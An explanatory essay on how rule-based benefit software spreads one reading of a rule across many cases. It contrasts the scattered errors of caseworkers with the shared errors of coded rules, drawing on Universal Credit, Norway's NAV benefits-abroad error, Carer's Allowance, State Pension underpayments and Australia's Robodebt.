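# Scattered and shared errors: what happens when one coded rule replaces many caseworkers

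## What changes when software applies one reading of a rule to everyone?

Governments make a very large number of decisions about individual cases, such as how much benefit a family receives, what tax a household owes, and whether a driver must pay a fine. For most of the twentieth century, officials called caseworkers made these decisions by reading a rule and applying it to one file at a time. In many agencies, software now makes most of them. Both caseworkers and software make wrong decisions, but a caseworker's mistake usually affects only one claimant, while a mistaken rule in a program produces the same wrong result in every case that meets the same condition.

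Suppose an invented benefit pays £700 a month to someone with no income, and its rule for wages is "reduce the payment by half of earnings received in the month". A claimant earns £600 a month, so she normally gets £400. Her employer usually pays her wages on the first, but this year 1 August is a Saturday, so she is paid on Friday 31 July. Because she was also paid on 1 July, she receives two wages in July and none in August.

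Suppose for now that the right payment for July is still £400, because the second wage is August's, paid a day early. Five caseworkers each decide the claim, and then a program decides it.

| Decided by | Treatment of the two wages | July payment | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker A | Adds them together and deducts half of £1,200 | £100 | −£300 |
| Caseworker B | Counts the 31 July wage as August's | £400 | none |
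| Caseworker C | Telephones the employer, hears about the early payday, counts one wage | £400 | none |
| Caseworker D | Adds them together but misreads the second payslip as £400 | £200 | −£200 |
| Caseworker E | Suspects an undeclared second job and pays nothing | £0 | −£400 |
| Program | Adds every wage dated in July and deducts half | £100 | −£300 |

The amount the claimant gets from the caseworkers depends on which of them handles her file. The program pays her £100 every time, and it pays the same to everyone else on her wage whose employer moved the same payday. In August it records no wages and pays the full £700, so under this simple rule she gets the missing £300 a month late, which helps only if her landlord will wait for the rent.

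### Who chooses the reading, and when

Lipsky (1980), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, called officials like these five street-level bureaucrats, meaning public employees who deal directly with citizens and have wide discretion over benefits and penalties. He argued that their decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out". In the example, "received in the month" has no settled meaning for a double wage until a caseworker comes across one. She then picks a reading for that claimant only, with the file open. Lipsky expected this discretion to last because, he wrote, society was not prepared to leave decisions about people to machines.

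Large agencies that handle routine claims turned out to be quite prepared for the switch to software. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces the change in the Dutch office that awarded student grants. Its officials once knew many of their applicants. They estimated the income of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and gave a girl less than a boy, reasoning that she could sew her own clothes. One department head saw a student drive up and concluded that car owners could fund their own studies.

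Computers came into use in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. Automating one step meant standardising the step before it, and by the early 1980s an official could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposed decision. In 1986 a new Student Finance Act set out the assessment in detail, and clerks who typed in forms replaced the officials who had judged them. Bovens and Zouridis call this stage a screen-level bureaucracy. From about 1996 the clerks began to disappear as applicants entered their own data. The result was a system-level bureaucracy, in which software designers decide how the rules apply and a specialist looks at a case only if the citizen complains or objects.

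Discretion remains, but the people who design the system now exercise it. Bovens and Zouridis count system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts as the new equivalents of the street-level bureaucrat, because they decide which definitions to use and what vague terms will mean. They make these decisions in advance, for everyone, without a case file in front of them. In the example, whoever writes the code must give "received in the month" an exact meaning before any claimant has had two wages in July. The designer may not notice making a choice, because an instruction to add up all wages dated in July looks like plain arithmetic, even though it applies caseworker A's reading.

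By the mid-2010s this way of working was common in parts of northern Europe. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that computers made 77% of decisions on Dutch child-benefit applications in 2014, and about 90% of decisions on the country's roughly 11 million yearly tax returns. *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy* (Roehl and Crompvoets, 2025) reports that software alone made 70 to 80% of decisions in three of the four Danish policy areas it covers: illness benefits, farm subsidies and property valuation. In the fourth, the return to work after long illness, officials still handled every case, and the system suggested the next step.

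The move to automation is less complete than the labels imply. Zouridis and colleagues cite research in which front-line staff kept some room for judgment that the system only hid, and they note that officials can still steer a result through the information they enter. A mistyped payslip can make one claim wrong even when a program does all the calculations. Agencies therefore produce both scattered and shared errors, and automation changes the mix of the two.

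### Scattered and shared errors

Caseworker D's misread payslip is a scattered error, a wrong decision whose cause is particular to one official or one case. So is caseworker E's suspicion, unless E's colleagues share the habit. The program's £100 is a shared error, a wrong decision that recurs across cases because of a common cause. Shared errors can also occur without software. If the agency sent all five caseworkers a memo telling them to add up every wage dated in July, and they followed it correctly, all five would underpay by £300.

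Researchers who study judgment describe such errors in terms of bias and noise. Bias is the average error in a set of judgments, as the psychologist Daniel Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly, and does not imply prejudice here. Noise is the unwanted variation around that average. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes it as "variability in judgments that should be identical". The five caseworkers pay £220 on average where £400 is right, so their bias is −£180. Their noise is the spread of their payments around £220, which has a standard deviation of £160. The program has a bias of −£300 and no noise.

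By a standard identity, the average squared error equals the square of the bias plus the square of the noise. For the caseworkers, this is 32,400 plus 25,600, or 58,000. For the program, it is 90,000. On this one claim, the agency has eliminated its inconsistency but increased its average squared error. If the designer had read the rule as caseworker B did, the program's bias and noise would both be zero. Automation removes the noise whichever reading the designer picks, but the bias depends entirely on that choice.

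Noise is also hard to see in a single case. Kahneman told Behavioral Scientist, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that it makes no sense to attribute the error in one judgment to noise, which is a statistical property of many judgments. A claimant who gets nothing from caseworker E has no way of knowing that caseworker B would have paid her £400.

The third term is the correlation of errors, the degree to which an error in one case makes an error in another more likely. If an auditor finds that caseworker D got this claim wrong, that is only weak evidence that B got a similar claim wrong, so the correlation is low. If she finds that the program got it wrong, she can predict the result for every claimant with the same pattern of wages, so the correlation among those cases is complete. The memo would make the caseworkers' errors nearly as correlated as the program's. Correlation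 by itself changes how wrong decisions cluster, but not how many to expect.

### Wrong only when a condition holds

A program with a mistaken rule is still right most of the time. In the example, it pays correctly in June, and it never underpays a claimant whose wages arrive on the 15th. The error occurs only when a payday falls near the start or end of a month and a weekend or bank holiday moves it into a different month.

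Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age, had almost exactly this fault. It is assessed over monthly periods that start from the date of each person's claim, and regulation 54 requires the calculation of earnings "to be based on the actual amounts received in that period". Danielle Johnson, who served school dinners for £472 a month, claimed on 31 August 2017, so each of her periods began on the last day of a month. Her employer paid her on the last working day of the month. When a month ended on a weekend, she was paid before the new period began, so two wages fell into one period and none into the next.

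Here the months did not even out. Working parents could earn a certain amount each month, the work allowance, before their benefit fell, but they lost that allowance in any month with no recorded wage. Meers's *Fatally upsetting the computer* puts the allowance lost in a year with four such shifts at £1,168. At the 63% rate at which wages then reduced the benefit, that meant roughly £736 less in benefit.

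The condition was unrelated to need. Claire Woods, who brought a linked case, had a sister whose periods on the same benefit started on the 15th and who never had the problem. In *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal judges thought the problem might affect 85,000 claimants. The government expected the scheme to cover about 6.5 million households.

The same rule can also affect people differently depending on their circumstances. *Pantellerisco & Ors v The Secretary of State for Work And Pensions* (Court of Appeal, 2021) describes Sharon Pantellerisco, who worked sixteen hours a week at the minimum wage and was paid every four weeks. In eleven months out of twelve, only four weeks' pay fell within her monthly assessment period. This put her below the earnings threshold for exemption from the benefit cap, a limit on total benefits, and she lost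 about £490 in each of those months. The department accepted that its regulations had this effect but maintained that the calculation was lawful.

### A bug or a contested reading

We have assumed so far that £400 is right, but the rule's wording does not settle that. The claimant did receive two wages in July, so an agency could defend £100 in good faith.

A bug is different from a contested reading of the law. If the designer meant to deduct half but typed 0.05 instead of 0.5, the program departs from its specification. Anyone who compares the two will find the error, and the agency will agree that it is one. The same comparison won't reveal a contested reading, because the program does what its designers intended. Only a court can finally decide whether they understood the law. Bovens and Zouridis mention an early example in which the designers of the Dutch student-finance system coded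 an interpretation of the travel-expenses provisions that the administrative court did not accept.

Johnson's case shows how long the doubt can last. In January 2019 two High Court judges found in *Johnson & Ors v SSWP* that the department had misread regulation 54, relying on the regulation's exact wording. It concerns earnings "in respect of" a period, and the figure must be "based on" the amounts received, a looser requirement than equalling them. That reading required an official to adjust the figure when a wage plainly belonged to another month.

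Seventeen months later the Court of Appeal reversed the High Court on this point, "with some reluctance". Lady Justice Rose observed that people also earn commission, advances and lump sums for months of work, and that the High Court's reading left unclear which of these would call for an adjustment. She also gave weight to the aim of having each award calculated by a computer instead of an official who could weigh the facts. The claimants still won, because the court held that the department had acted irrationally in refusing to add a narrow exception for a shift in paydays that could be predicted from the calendar.

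So one court found that the calculation misread the law, while the next found that it read the law correctly and that the fault lay in the missing exception. Testing the software against its specification could not have revealed either problem. It is also unclear whether anyone chose the outcome. Rose went through the department's planning papers and found no evidence that officials had raised the problem with the minister or that he had decided to accept it. I would not quite call that a bug, but it is hardly a considered reading either, and the same is probably true of many coded rules.

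### What there is to compare

Paul Miller, the New South Wales Ombudsman, wrote *A New 'Machinery of Government'* after Australia's Robodebt scheme had used one averaging rule to produce hundreds of thousands of wrong debts. He expects mistakes in translating law into code to remain the most common source of unlawful conduct in automated decisions. He also thinks automation is likely to magnify the scale of an error, can make it harder to detect, and may make it slower and more expensive to correct. These are an experienced official's expectations, not measurements, but they identify what a comparison has to cover: the size of the harm, the chance that someone notices, and redress, meaning correction, repayment and compensation. In each case, the software should be compared with what caseworkers A to E would have done with the same claims, since a perfect official was never an option.

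In the case of Universal Credit, the error may have affected 85,000 claimants. Three days after the judgment, a minister told the Commons that the department knew of around 1,000 who had disputed their earnings and fell within the affected group, and that finding the rest was hard (Hansard, *Universal Credit*, 2020). That December an opposition MP asked whether claimants would get back what they had already lost. The government replied by pointing to new legislation that would move the extra wage into another period in future (UK Parliament, *Universal Credit*, 2020).

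## How scattered are the errors of human officials?

The five invented caseworkers paid four different amounts on one claim. Real officials seldom decide the same file, so their answers are hard to compare directly. United States asylum courts, where immigration judges decide whether people who fear persecution at home may stay, come close to allowing that comparison because a clerk often assigns each new case to a judge at random. *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, from TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University, compares this to a drug trial in which chance decides who gets which treatment. Given enough randomly assigned cases, every judge in a court receives an equivalent mix of applicants, so a gap between two judges' grant rates must come from the judges.

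*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that Colombian applicants in Miami had a 5% chance of asylum before one judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building. *Asylum grant rates by judge's gender and previous work experience* (Pickens, 2019) charts the study's figures, which show that female judges granted 54% of claims and male judges 37%. Among judges who had once worked for a non-governmental organisation, women granted 64% and men 43%. Judges who had worked for the government granted fewer claims than average.

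Comparisons between courts are weaker evidence. The Star Tribune reported that judges across the country approved 35% of asylum applications between 2018 and 2023, while the strictest judge in Minnesota approved 11%. Some of that difference may come from the applicants. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Continues to Depend on the Judge Assigned* reports that grant rates vary with nationality, and that judges deny 91% of applicants who have no lawyer. It adds that disparities between judges shrank for a time but had risen markedly again by 2016, while the courts' backlog grew.

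The pattern was familiar to lawyers who knew the American disability system. In *Refugee Roulette in an administrative law context*, Taylor called it déjà vu and described attempts to reform disability decisions as an "unhappy history".

Studies of disability assessment are closer to the table of caseworkers, because two or more professionals judge the same claimant. *Inter-rater agreement of disability evaluation* (Barth, de Boer and colleagues, 2017) systematically reviewed 23 such studies from 12 countries. *The reproducibility of structured functional assessments in a social security setting* summarizes the review's result as "low to fair" reproducibility. Assessors agreed more when they followed a structured procedure and recorded their findings in a structured form.

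That paper also distinguishes reliability, or how consistently assessors tell claimants apart, from agreement, or how close their ratings are. Suppose one doctor rates three claimants as able to do 20%, 40% and 60% of a normal job, and a colleague rates them at 40%, 60% and 80%. Both rank the claimants in the same order, so their reliability is perfect. But if the benefit goes to people rated below 50%, the second claimant qualifies under the first doctor's rating but not the colleague's.

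The cleanest way to measure scatter is to give many professionals the same written case. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call this a noise audit, and describe one at an insurance company whose underwriters priced the same realistic risks. The typical difference between two underwriters was 55% of the average of their two prices, about five times what the company's executives had expected. Underwriters are not public officials, but these were trained staff at a single firm.

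### What disagreement proves

If two officials give different answers to a question that has one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, and the same reasoning applies to grant rates. Suppose two judges in one court each hear 100 comparable claims, and one grants 20 while the other grants 60. If 35 claims in each batch deserve to succeed, the first judge has wrongly refused at least 15 people and the second has wrongly accepted at least 25, for a total of at least 40 mistakes. If 50 deserve to succeed, the minimums are 30 and 10, which also total 40, and no other number gives a lower total. For the two Miami judges, the same calculation gives at least 83 wrong decisions in every 200.

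The calculation does not identify which judge or which decisions were mistaken, because that requires knowing the right answer. It also assumes that there is one. Asylum is a discretionary form of relief, as TRAC's *Asylum Success Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* points out, so the law may allow two judges to differ on the same facts, and some of the gap may be lawful variation.

Similar grant rates prove even less, because two judges who each grant 40 claims may be granting them to different sorts of people. TRAC found that denial rates varied widely among judges in New York, San Francisco and Baltimore, but less in Houston and Miami, which also have many judges. A narrow range could mean that a court's judges apply the law well, or that they all lean the same way.

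### Norway's rule on benefits abroad

For years, nearly everyone in Norway who handled one kind of benefit case gave the same wrong answer. Norway is not in the European Union, but it belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends most of the EU's single market to it. EEA rules take precedence over other Norwegian law. One of them, article 21 of a 2004 regulation on social security, entitles people insured in one member state to cash sickness benefits from that state while they are "residing or staying" in another.

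The regulation took effect in Norway on 1 June 2012. But Norwegian legislation kept an older condition that people had to stay in Norway to receive work assessment allowance, a benefit for those whose health keeps them from working (Supreme Court of Norway, *HR-2021-1453-S*, 2021). Similar conditions applied to sick pay and to a benefit for parents caring for a sick child.

The Norwegian Labour and Welfare Administration (NAV) thought it could apply both rules. It read the right to receive benefits abroad as covering only people who had moved their home to another EEA country. A person who kept the benefit after settling in Spain could have lost it for spending a weekend there. NAV stopped payments to several thousand people or demanded the money back, in many cases several hundred thousand kroner. Prosecutors charged some of them with benefit fraud, and courts sent some to prison.

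NAV employed specialists in EEA law, who were the people most likely to notice that these cases were being decided wrongly. But most of the people affected were Norwegians who had never lived or worked in another member state, and staff failed to classify their files as EEA cases, so the files never reached the specialists.

A few people did question the reading. NewsInEnglish.no reports that NAV employees had asked "Are Norwegian citizens EEA citizens?" and whether the right to take a benefit abroad covered a stay as well as a move. Between June 2017 and the summer of 2018, the body that hears social security appeals set aside several of NAV's decisions. The government did not disclose the mistake until October 2019. NewsInEnglish.no (2019) reported at the time that up to 2,400 people had wrongly received repayment orders or even prison sentences.

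The Norwegian government's official inquiry, *Blindsonen* ("The Blind Spot", 2020), placed the main responsibility on NAV. It assigned a considerable share to the ministry, the social security appeals court, the prosecuting authority, lawyers, the ordinary courts and academics, because none of them had paid enough attention to the consequences of EEA law. According to NewsInEnglish.no's *Commission*, the inquiry's legal experts thought the violations might go back further than first believed. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that the requirement to stay in Norway breached both the 2004 regulation and the freedom to receive services in other EEA countries.

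In principle, several people could catch a legal mistake in a fraud case. Suppose an official, a prosecutor, a defence lawyer and a judge each have a one-in-five chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, all four will miss it in about one case in 625. If they miss it for the same reason, that can rise to one case in five. In Norway, all four relied on the same domestic statute and habitually treated a holiday as a matter for national law, so each new stage added little protection.

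### Carer's Allowance and the averaging of earnings

The Norwegian error came from an interpretation that several professions shared. A shared error can also start with an internal instruction, like the invented memo about wages dated in July.

Carer's Allowance is a British benefit for people who spend at least 35 hours a week looking after a disabled person. It was worth £83.30 a week in 2025–26. From April 2025, carers could also earn up to £196 a week from paid work, after tax and certain expenses. A carer who earns a penny more loses the whole week's allowance.

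Regulations made in 1996 soften this for people whose pay fluctuates. An official may average their earnings over a recognisable cycle of work or, if there is no cycle, over five weeks or another period that gives a more accurate figure. A carer who earns £150 in four weeks out of five and £230 in the fifth averages £166 a week, so an official who averages her earnings lets her keep every payment. An official who looks at each week separately takes away £83.30 for the week she earned £230, usually after the department has paid it, which leaves her in debt.

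The regulation allows officials to average but does not say when they must. *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (Sayce, 2025), written for the government, describes the variation that followed. Some of it was scattered. Decisions differed between officials and over time, and tribunals also disagreed. In 2003 one tribunal called averaging a matter of judgment that might have no "right" answer.

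Guidance from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) that was inconsistent with the regulations then pushed the decisions in one direction. In a 2012 case, a tribunal judge said officials did not have to "attempt to guess the future" from past earnings. The department concluded that they could average earnings only in advance, not over wages a carer had already received. In 2020 it wrote this approach into unpublished operational guidance, with conditions so strict that several staff told Sayce they had never had a case that met them. Others said one came up "once in a blue moon". She could not tell why the department had introduced the guidance, and found no sign that it had tested the text or asked its policy and legal teams for much help.

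The UK government's *Government Response to the Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (2025) accepts that the mistake began earlier, with averaging guidance that failed to reflect the law from 2015 until the summer of 2025.

It is uncertain how many carers owe money because of averaging. Between 2019 and 2024, the department detected an earnings-related overpayment for one in five claimants who combined caring with a job, and it examined only about half of the alerts it received from the tax authority. Not all of these debts arose from averaging. Some carers had received late wages or back pay, some had expenses that officials should have deducted, and some did earn too much.

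The department began reassessing cases on 13 April 2026. In a ministerial statement that day, the government said it expected to review more than 200,000 cases and to reduce, cancel or refund the debts of about 25,000 carers (UK Parliament, *Progress on responding to the recommendations from the Independent Review into overpayments*, 2026). If those estimates hold, staff will review roughly eight cases for every carer they help. The government set aside £75 million over three financial years, though the minister hoped to finish in two (Parallel Parliament, *Carer’s Allowance Overpayments Debate*, 2026). The department has deleted the data on some older cases and planned to open an online form for those carers in late 2026.

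The department kept collecting during the exercise, as the minister, Stephen Timms, confirmed in February that it would (Parallel Parliament, *Carer's Allowance*, 2026). In a letter published by UK Parliament, a parliamentary committee objected that carers were facing new demands based on "unlawful and discredited policy guidance". Carers were still waiting in October, when Timms told MPs that most of them did not need to do anything because the department already had their information (UK Parliament, *Carer's Allowance*, 2026).

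### Forgotten prompts in the State Pension

Scattered errors can accumulate unseen for decades, as they did in the British State Pension. They are therefore not necessarily safer than shared errors, even though some officials in these cases got the answer right.

For people who reached pension age before April 2016, a pension could rise because of events in someone else's life. The BBC's *Catalogue of errors led to £1bn of state pension underpayments* explains that a married woman with a poor contribution record could claim 60% of the basic pension on her husband's record. Widows and widowers could inherit extra entitlement, and some people were due an increase at 80.

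The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the underpayment of State Pension* (2021) describes how a caseworker who foresaw a change had to set a prompt by hand, so that somebody would return to the file when the husband retired or the pensioner turned 80. Caseworkers sometimes forgot to set the prompt. Even when they did set it, a colleague might not act on it for a long time, because managers gave priority to new claims. Staff had to consult at least three computer systems and apply rules that only a small group of specialists fully understood.

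The earliest underpayment that the department had found by 2021 dated from 1985. From 2009 its quality checks focused on whether staff had handled a recent event correctly, such as a change of address, rather than on whether the whole pension was right. The department also estimated error by checking a sample of payments, but the underpayments in any one year were too small for the sample to reveal a serious problem. It did not ask whether the individual mistakes it found had a common cause. Pensioners, a former pensions minister and a journalist alerted the department to the problem in 2020.

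DWP's *State Pension underpayments* (2025) gives the following totals for the correction exercise, which ran from January 2021 to March 2025. The percentages are added here.

| Group | Cases reviewed | Underpayments found | Share of cases | Average arrears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married | 321,439 | 47,004 | 15% | £5,553 |
| Widowed | 465,316 | 50,261 | 11% | £11,725 |
| Over 80 | 90,753 | 33,683 | 37% | £2,203 |

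The department owed £804.7 million on 130,948 underpayments. Spread evenly over the 36 years from 1985 to 2021, that is about £22 million a year. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) puts the cost of the State Pension in 2025–26 at £145.8 billion, of which the department underpaid an estimated £390 million. Even allowing for lower spending in earlier decades, a sample could easily miss a problem of this size. Before the final count, the department's estimate of the number of pensioners underpaid had risen from 134,000 to 237,000, the figure quoted in Which?'s *State pension underpayments hit £670m*.

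Each forgotten prompt was a scattered error, but the errors did not cancel out. A caseworker who forgets to raise a pension always pays too little, so thousands of separate oversights produced a bias towards underpayment. The errors also had some causes in common, including instructions that were hard to follow, weak training and the priority given to new claims. The same conditions led some staff to make new errors while correcting the old ones between January and June 2021.

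### What software adds to correlation that is already there

A simple model can put slips, guidance and code on one scale. It treats the error in each case as the sum of two unrelated parts. The common part is the same in all similar cases and depends on how the agency reads the rule in its guidance, training or code. The individual part comes from the particular official or file. The correlation between the errors in two similar cases is the variance of the common part divided by the variance of the sum, where variance is the square of the standard deviation.

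Suppose the common part of the error has a standard deviation of £60 and the individual part has one of £120. The correlation between errors is then 3,600 divided by 18,000, or 0.2. If a program replaces the officials and applies the reading already in the guidance, the individual part disappears and the common part stays the same, so the correlation rises to 1. The program repeats the existing mistake without the differences between officials that had protected some claimants from it.

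How much that matters depends on how uniform an agency's decisions already are. NAV's decisions on short trips abroad were so uniform that a program applying the same reading of the rules would have changed few of them. Carer's Allowance decisions were less uniform, since officials and tribunals did not all treat fluctuating earnings alike. State Pension decisions were probably less uniform still, and the National Audit Office suggested in 2021 that the department consider automating more of its work. A program that raised every eligible pension on the pensioner's 80th birthday would have needed no prompts, and it would have missed people only if its author had left out a group of pensioners.

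## How did one averaging rule produce hundreds of thousands of wrong debts?

In Norway and in the Carer's Allowance cases, officials misread the law without relying on software. Australian officials adopted a new misreading while planning an automated system, which then applied it to about 433,000 people. Between July 2015 and November 2019, under the scheme that became known as Robodebt, the government told these people that they had been overpaid benefits and had to pay some of the money back. It calculated their debts by averaging each person's earnings over time, as if they had earned the same amount every fortnight.

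### From the statute to the letter

Many people handle a legal rule before software applies it to anyone. The table shows the steps for the invented benefit, with its two wages in July, from the statute to the letter the claimant receives.

| Link | What someone produces | Where a reading of the law can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | "Earnings received in the month" | Legislators leave open which month an early wage belongs to |
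| Policy choice | A decision to go by the date of payment | Officials settle the question, perhaps because one answer is easier to administer |
| Software requirement | "Add all wages dated in the calendar month" | An analyst turns a general policy into an instruction with no exceptions |
| Code | A query that adds up payments from the 1st to the 31st | A programmer decides what happens when a date is missing or an employer corrects a payslip |
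| Data feed | A monthly file from employers | The file gives the date of payment but not the days worked, which rules out other readings |
| Letters | A notice with a 14-day deadline | Someone decides whether to treat silence as agreement |

The later, seemingly technical links can also settle legal questions. If employers report only the date of payment, no program can assign a wage to the month the claimant earned it, even if the policy requires it. An agency that treats silence as agreement has decided who must prove that a payment was wrong.

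American lawsuits give some idea of which links fail. In *How Do Algorithmic Decision‐Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, Gules-Guctas analysed 71 federal and state court dockets in which people contested algorithm-based decisions on disability, unemployment and food benefits. She traced departures from the law to flawed data, poor design choices and system limits. In the invented case, an employer's file with the wrong payday would be flawed data, and the decision to go by the date of payment would be a design choice. A database with a single field for each month's wages would be a system limit, because staff could not record that one payment had come early.

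The dockets show how such systems fail, but not how often, because each began with someone who went to court. In her dissertation, *Naming And Blaming*, Gules-Guctas found that getting a legal remedy depended on claimants persisting when they could not tell what had caused a decision, and on whether they could argue that the agency had denied them due process. An error that claimants blame on themselves may never reach court.

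Sometimes nobody in an agency can trace how its software reaches a decision. *The Automated Administrative State* describes a dispute over software in Arkansas's Medicaid programme, which provides health care to people on low incomes. State officials admitted that they did not know how the system worked. They had missed errors that the people suing them found, and often lacked the expertise to find them. A federal court ordered the state to stop using the software.

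### Dividing a year by 26

In Australia, the Department of Social Services handled benefits law and policy, while the Department of Human Services (later Services Australia) made the payments through Centrelink. The law based each payment on the recipient's income in that fortnight, so recipients reported their earnings to Centrelink every fortnight.

Human Services wanted to use the tax office's income figures from employers to find people who had reported too little income, but the figures covered longer periods than the fortnights people reported on. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the method. The system divided a person's employment income for the tax year equally among the year's fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported for each one. If the average was higher, the system asked the person to explain the difference.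 Without a satisfactory explanation, the department demanded some of the benefit back.

Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, a total of A$13,000. She then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the tax year on Newstart Allowance, the main unemployment benefit at the time. While on the benefit, she correctly reports that she is earning nothing. Averaging divides A$13,000 by 26 and assigns her A$500 in every fortnight, including those when she had no work.

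In 2014–15, a person on Newstart could earn A$100 a fortnight before losing any benefit. The payment then fell by 50 cents for each dollar between A$100 and A$250, and by 60 cents for each dollar above A$250. An assumed income of A$500 a fortnight reduces the payment by A$75 plus A$150, or A$225. Over 13 fortnights, that produces a debt of A$2,925, although the woman owes nothing.

The table compares her with two people who have steady jobs and receive some Newstart all year.

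| Worker | Actual earnings | Earnings reported while on benefit | Averaged earnings | Calculated debt | True debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, reports correctly | A$500 every fortnight | A$500 | A$500 | A$0 | A$0 |
| Steady, reports too little | A$500 every fortnight | A$300 | A$500 | A$3,120 | A$3,120 |
| Works half the year | A$1,000 for 13 fortnights, then nothing | A$0 | A$500 | A$2,925 | A$0 |

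All three earned A$13,000 over the year, so their annual incomes don't show how they differ. For the steady workers, the average equals what they earned, and the method calculates the second worker's debt correctly. It fails for the third because she earned all her money before she claimed.

People on benefits are especially likely to have irregular earnings. In the Federal Court case *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Murphy said it should have been obvious to senior officials and the minister that many recipients did casual, part-time or intermittent work. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the later public inquiry, noted in an article for Austaxpolicy that averaging works particularly badly for students because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. Australia's tax year runs from July to June, so a student who works full-time until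 February and then claims a student benefit has full-time wages and benefit payments in the same tax year.

Murphy describes a slightly different calculation, in which the system spread the income over "the relevant period of employment". If the tax record gave the right dates for the woman's job, this would assign her A$1,000 in each fortnight she worked and nothing afterwards, and she would have no debt. But a casual worker who earned A$1,000 one fortnight and nothing the next would still appear to have hidden A$500 in the second, because the system would average the income across both.

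The court's 2021 declarations make a similar distinction between steady and irregular earners. Under them, a debt decision was invalid if it relied solely on averaged tax data, without other evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant amount.

### Who had to prove the debt

Before Robodebt, Human Services also compared tax records with reported earnings, but on a much smaller scale. It reviewed about 20,000 files with discrepancies for each year, according to extracts from the inquiry's report reposted by Self-Employed Australia. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (AIhub, 2023) reports that compliance officers investigated the discrepancies and contacted the people involved. An officer who opened the woman's file could have seen that she claimed Newstart just as her job ended.

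In July 2016 the department launched an online system that "automates much of the investigation", according to a Commonwealth Ombudsman paper. Just before Christmas, it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports. Staff had previously reviewed about that many files in a year. The inquiry found "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts or notifying people during this phase.

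The letters also moved the burden of proof onto recipients. Murphy describes a first letter that told the recipient the tax office's figures differed from Centrelink's records and asked them to confirm or update the information by a set date. If the recipient sent nothing, or too little to explain the difference, the system treated their earnings as equal in every fortnight. A second letter then stated the debt. The government could take the money from a tax refund or bank account and add a penalty.

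People often struggled to find payslips and bank statements because some of the periods under review were several years old, going back as far as 2010–11. For someone with irregular earnings, the debt therefore depended partly on which records they could still find. Two people with identical work histories could get different results if one had kept her payslips and the other needed copies from an employer that had closed.

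The inquiry pointed out that a discrepancy did not necessarily mean that anyone had been overpaid. It also criticised internal legal advice that seemed to assume that whenever averaging produced a debt, the recipient must have failed to report a change in income. The inquiry called this an "extraordinary assumption". The assumption mattered because the department could charge a penalty only if the person had broken the reporting rules.

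### The legal warnings

Officials warned that the method was unlawful before anyone had built the system. In November 2014, David Mason, an acting director at Social Services, wrote that his branch would not support a proposal that did "not accord with legislation", because the law assessed employment income fortnightly. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* quotes his email and reports that an assistant director at Human Services had reservations because nobody had tested the idea with policy or legal staff. A colleague shared these reservations but felt pressed for time.

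The department's in-house lawyers also advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, was briefed that the plan would need new legislation. On 20 February, he agreed that officials should develop the plan and work on the necessary changes to policy and law.

By 3 March, officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal that said no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging and stated, "The new approach will not change how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". A Cabinet committee approved the plan on 25 March as part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

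The inquiry was the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by the former judge Catherine Holmes. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) reproduces the Commission's account of these weeks. The Commission called the statement in the Cabinet proposal false. It found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he did not ask why the advice on legislation had apparently been reversed.

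The Robodebt program did what its designers intended, but it relied on a reading of the law that the department responsible for that law had already advised against. Robodebt was therefore neither a bug nor an ordinary dispute over what the law meant.

By the end of 2016 the debts had attracted wide public criticism, and Human Services paused the online system in January 2017 to improve it. In April the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the system was operating lawfully. Human Services then resumed it.

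The Ombudsman had based that conclusion on misleading information. This included a false claim that Human Services had changed how it would use averaging since the 2014 advice, according to Royal Commission findings quoted by the National Anti-Corruption Commission. Social Services also supplied new legal advice, which the Royal Commission found to be incorrect and influenced by pressure on the lawyer who gave it.

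Other warnings followed. InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023) reports that Mark Gladman, a senior lawyer at Human Services, told the Royal Commission he had raised concerns in 2017. Civil Service World's *Rage against the machine* reports that a review begun in 2017 found "a lot of flaws" before the department discontinued it, and that a private law firm cast doubt on the scheme's lawfulness in 2018.

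### Twenty-nine tribunal decisions and one test case

Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could replace a department's decision with its own. By 30 May 2017, the tribunal had rejected averaged tax data as a basis for a debt in about 29 decisions. The government did not change the method or take any of these cases to a court that could settle the question for everyone. Each successful appeal corrected one person's debt, while the system kept using the same calculation for others.

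In May 2018, Human Services referred a tribunal decision to Social Services, which then sought advice from outside lawyers. Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* describes this episode and the departments' wider failure to share legal advice. The Royal Commission later recommended a system for alerting senior officials to significant tribunal decisions. It also wanted the tribunal's successor to publish important first-instance social security decisions.

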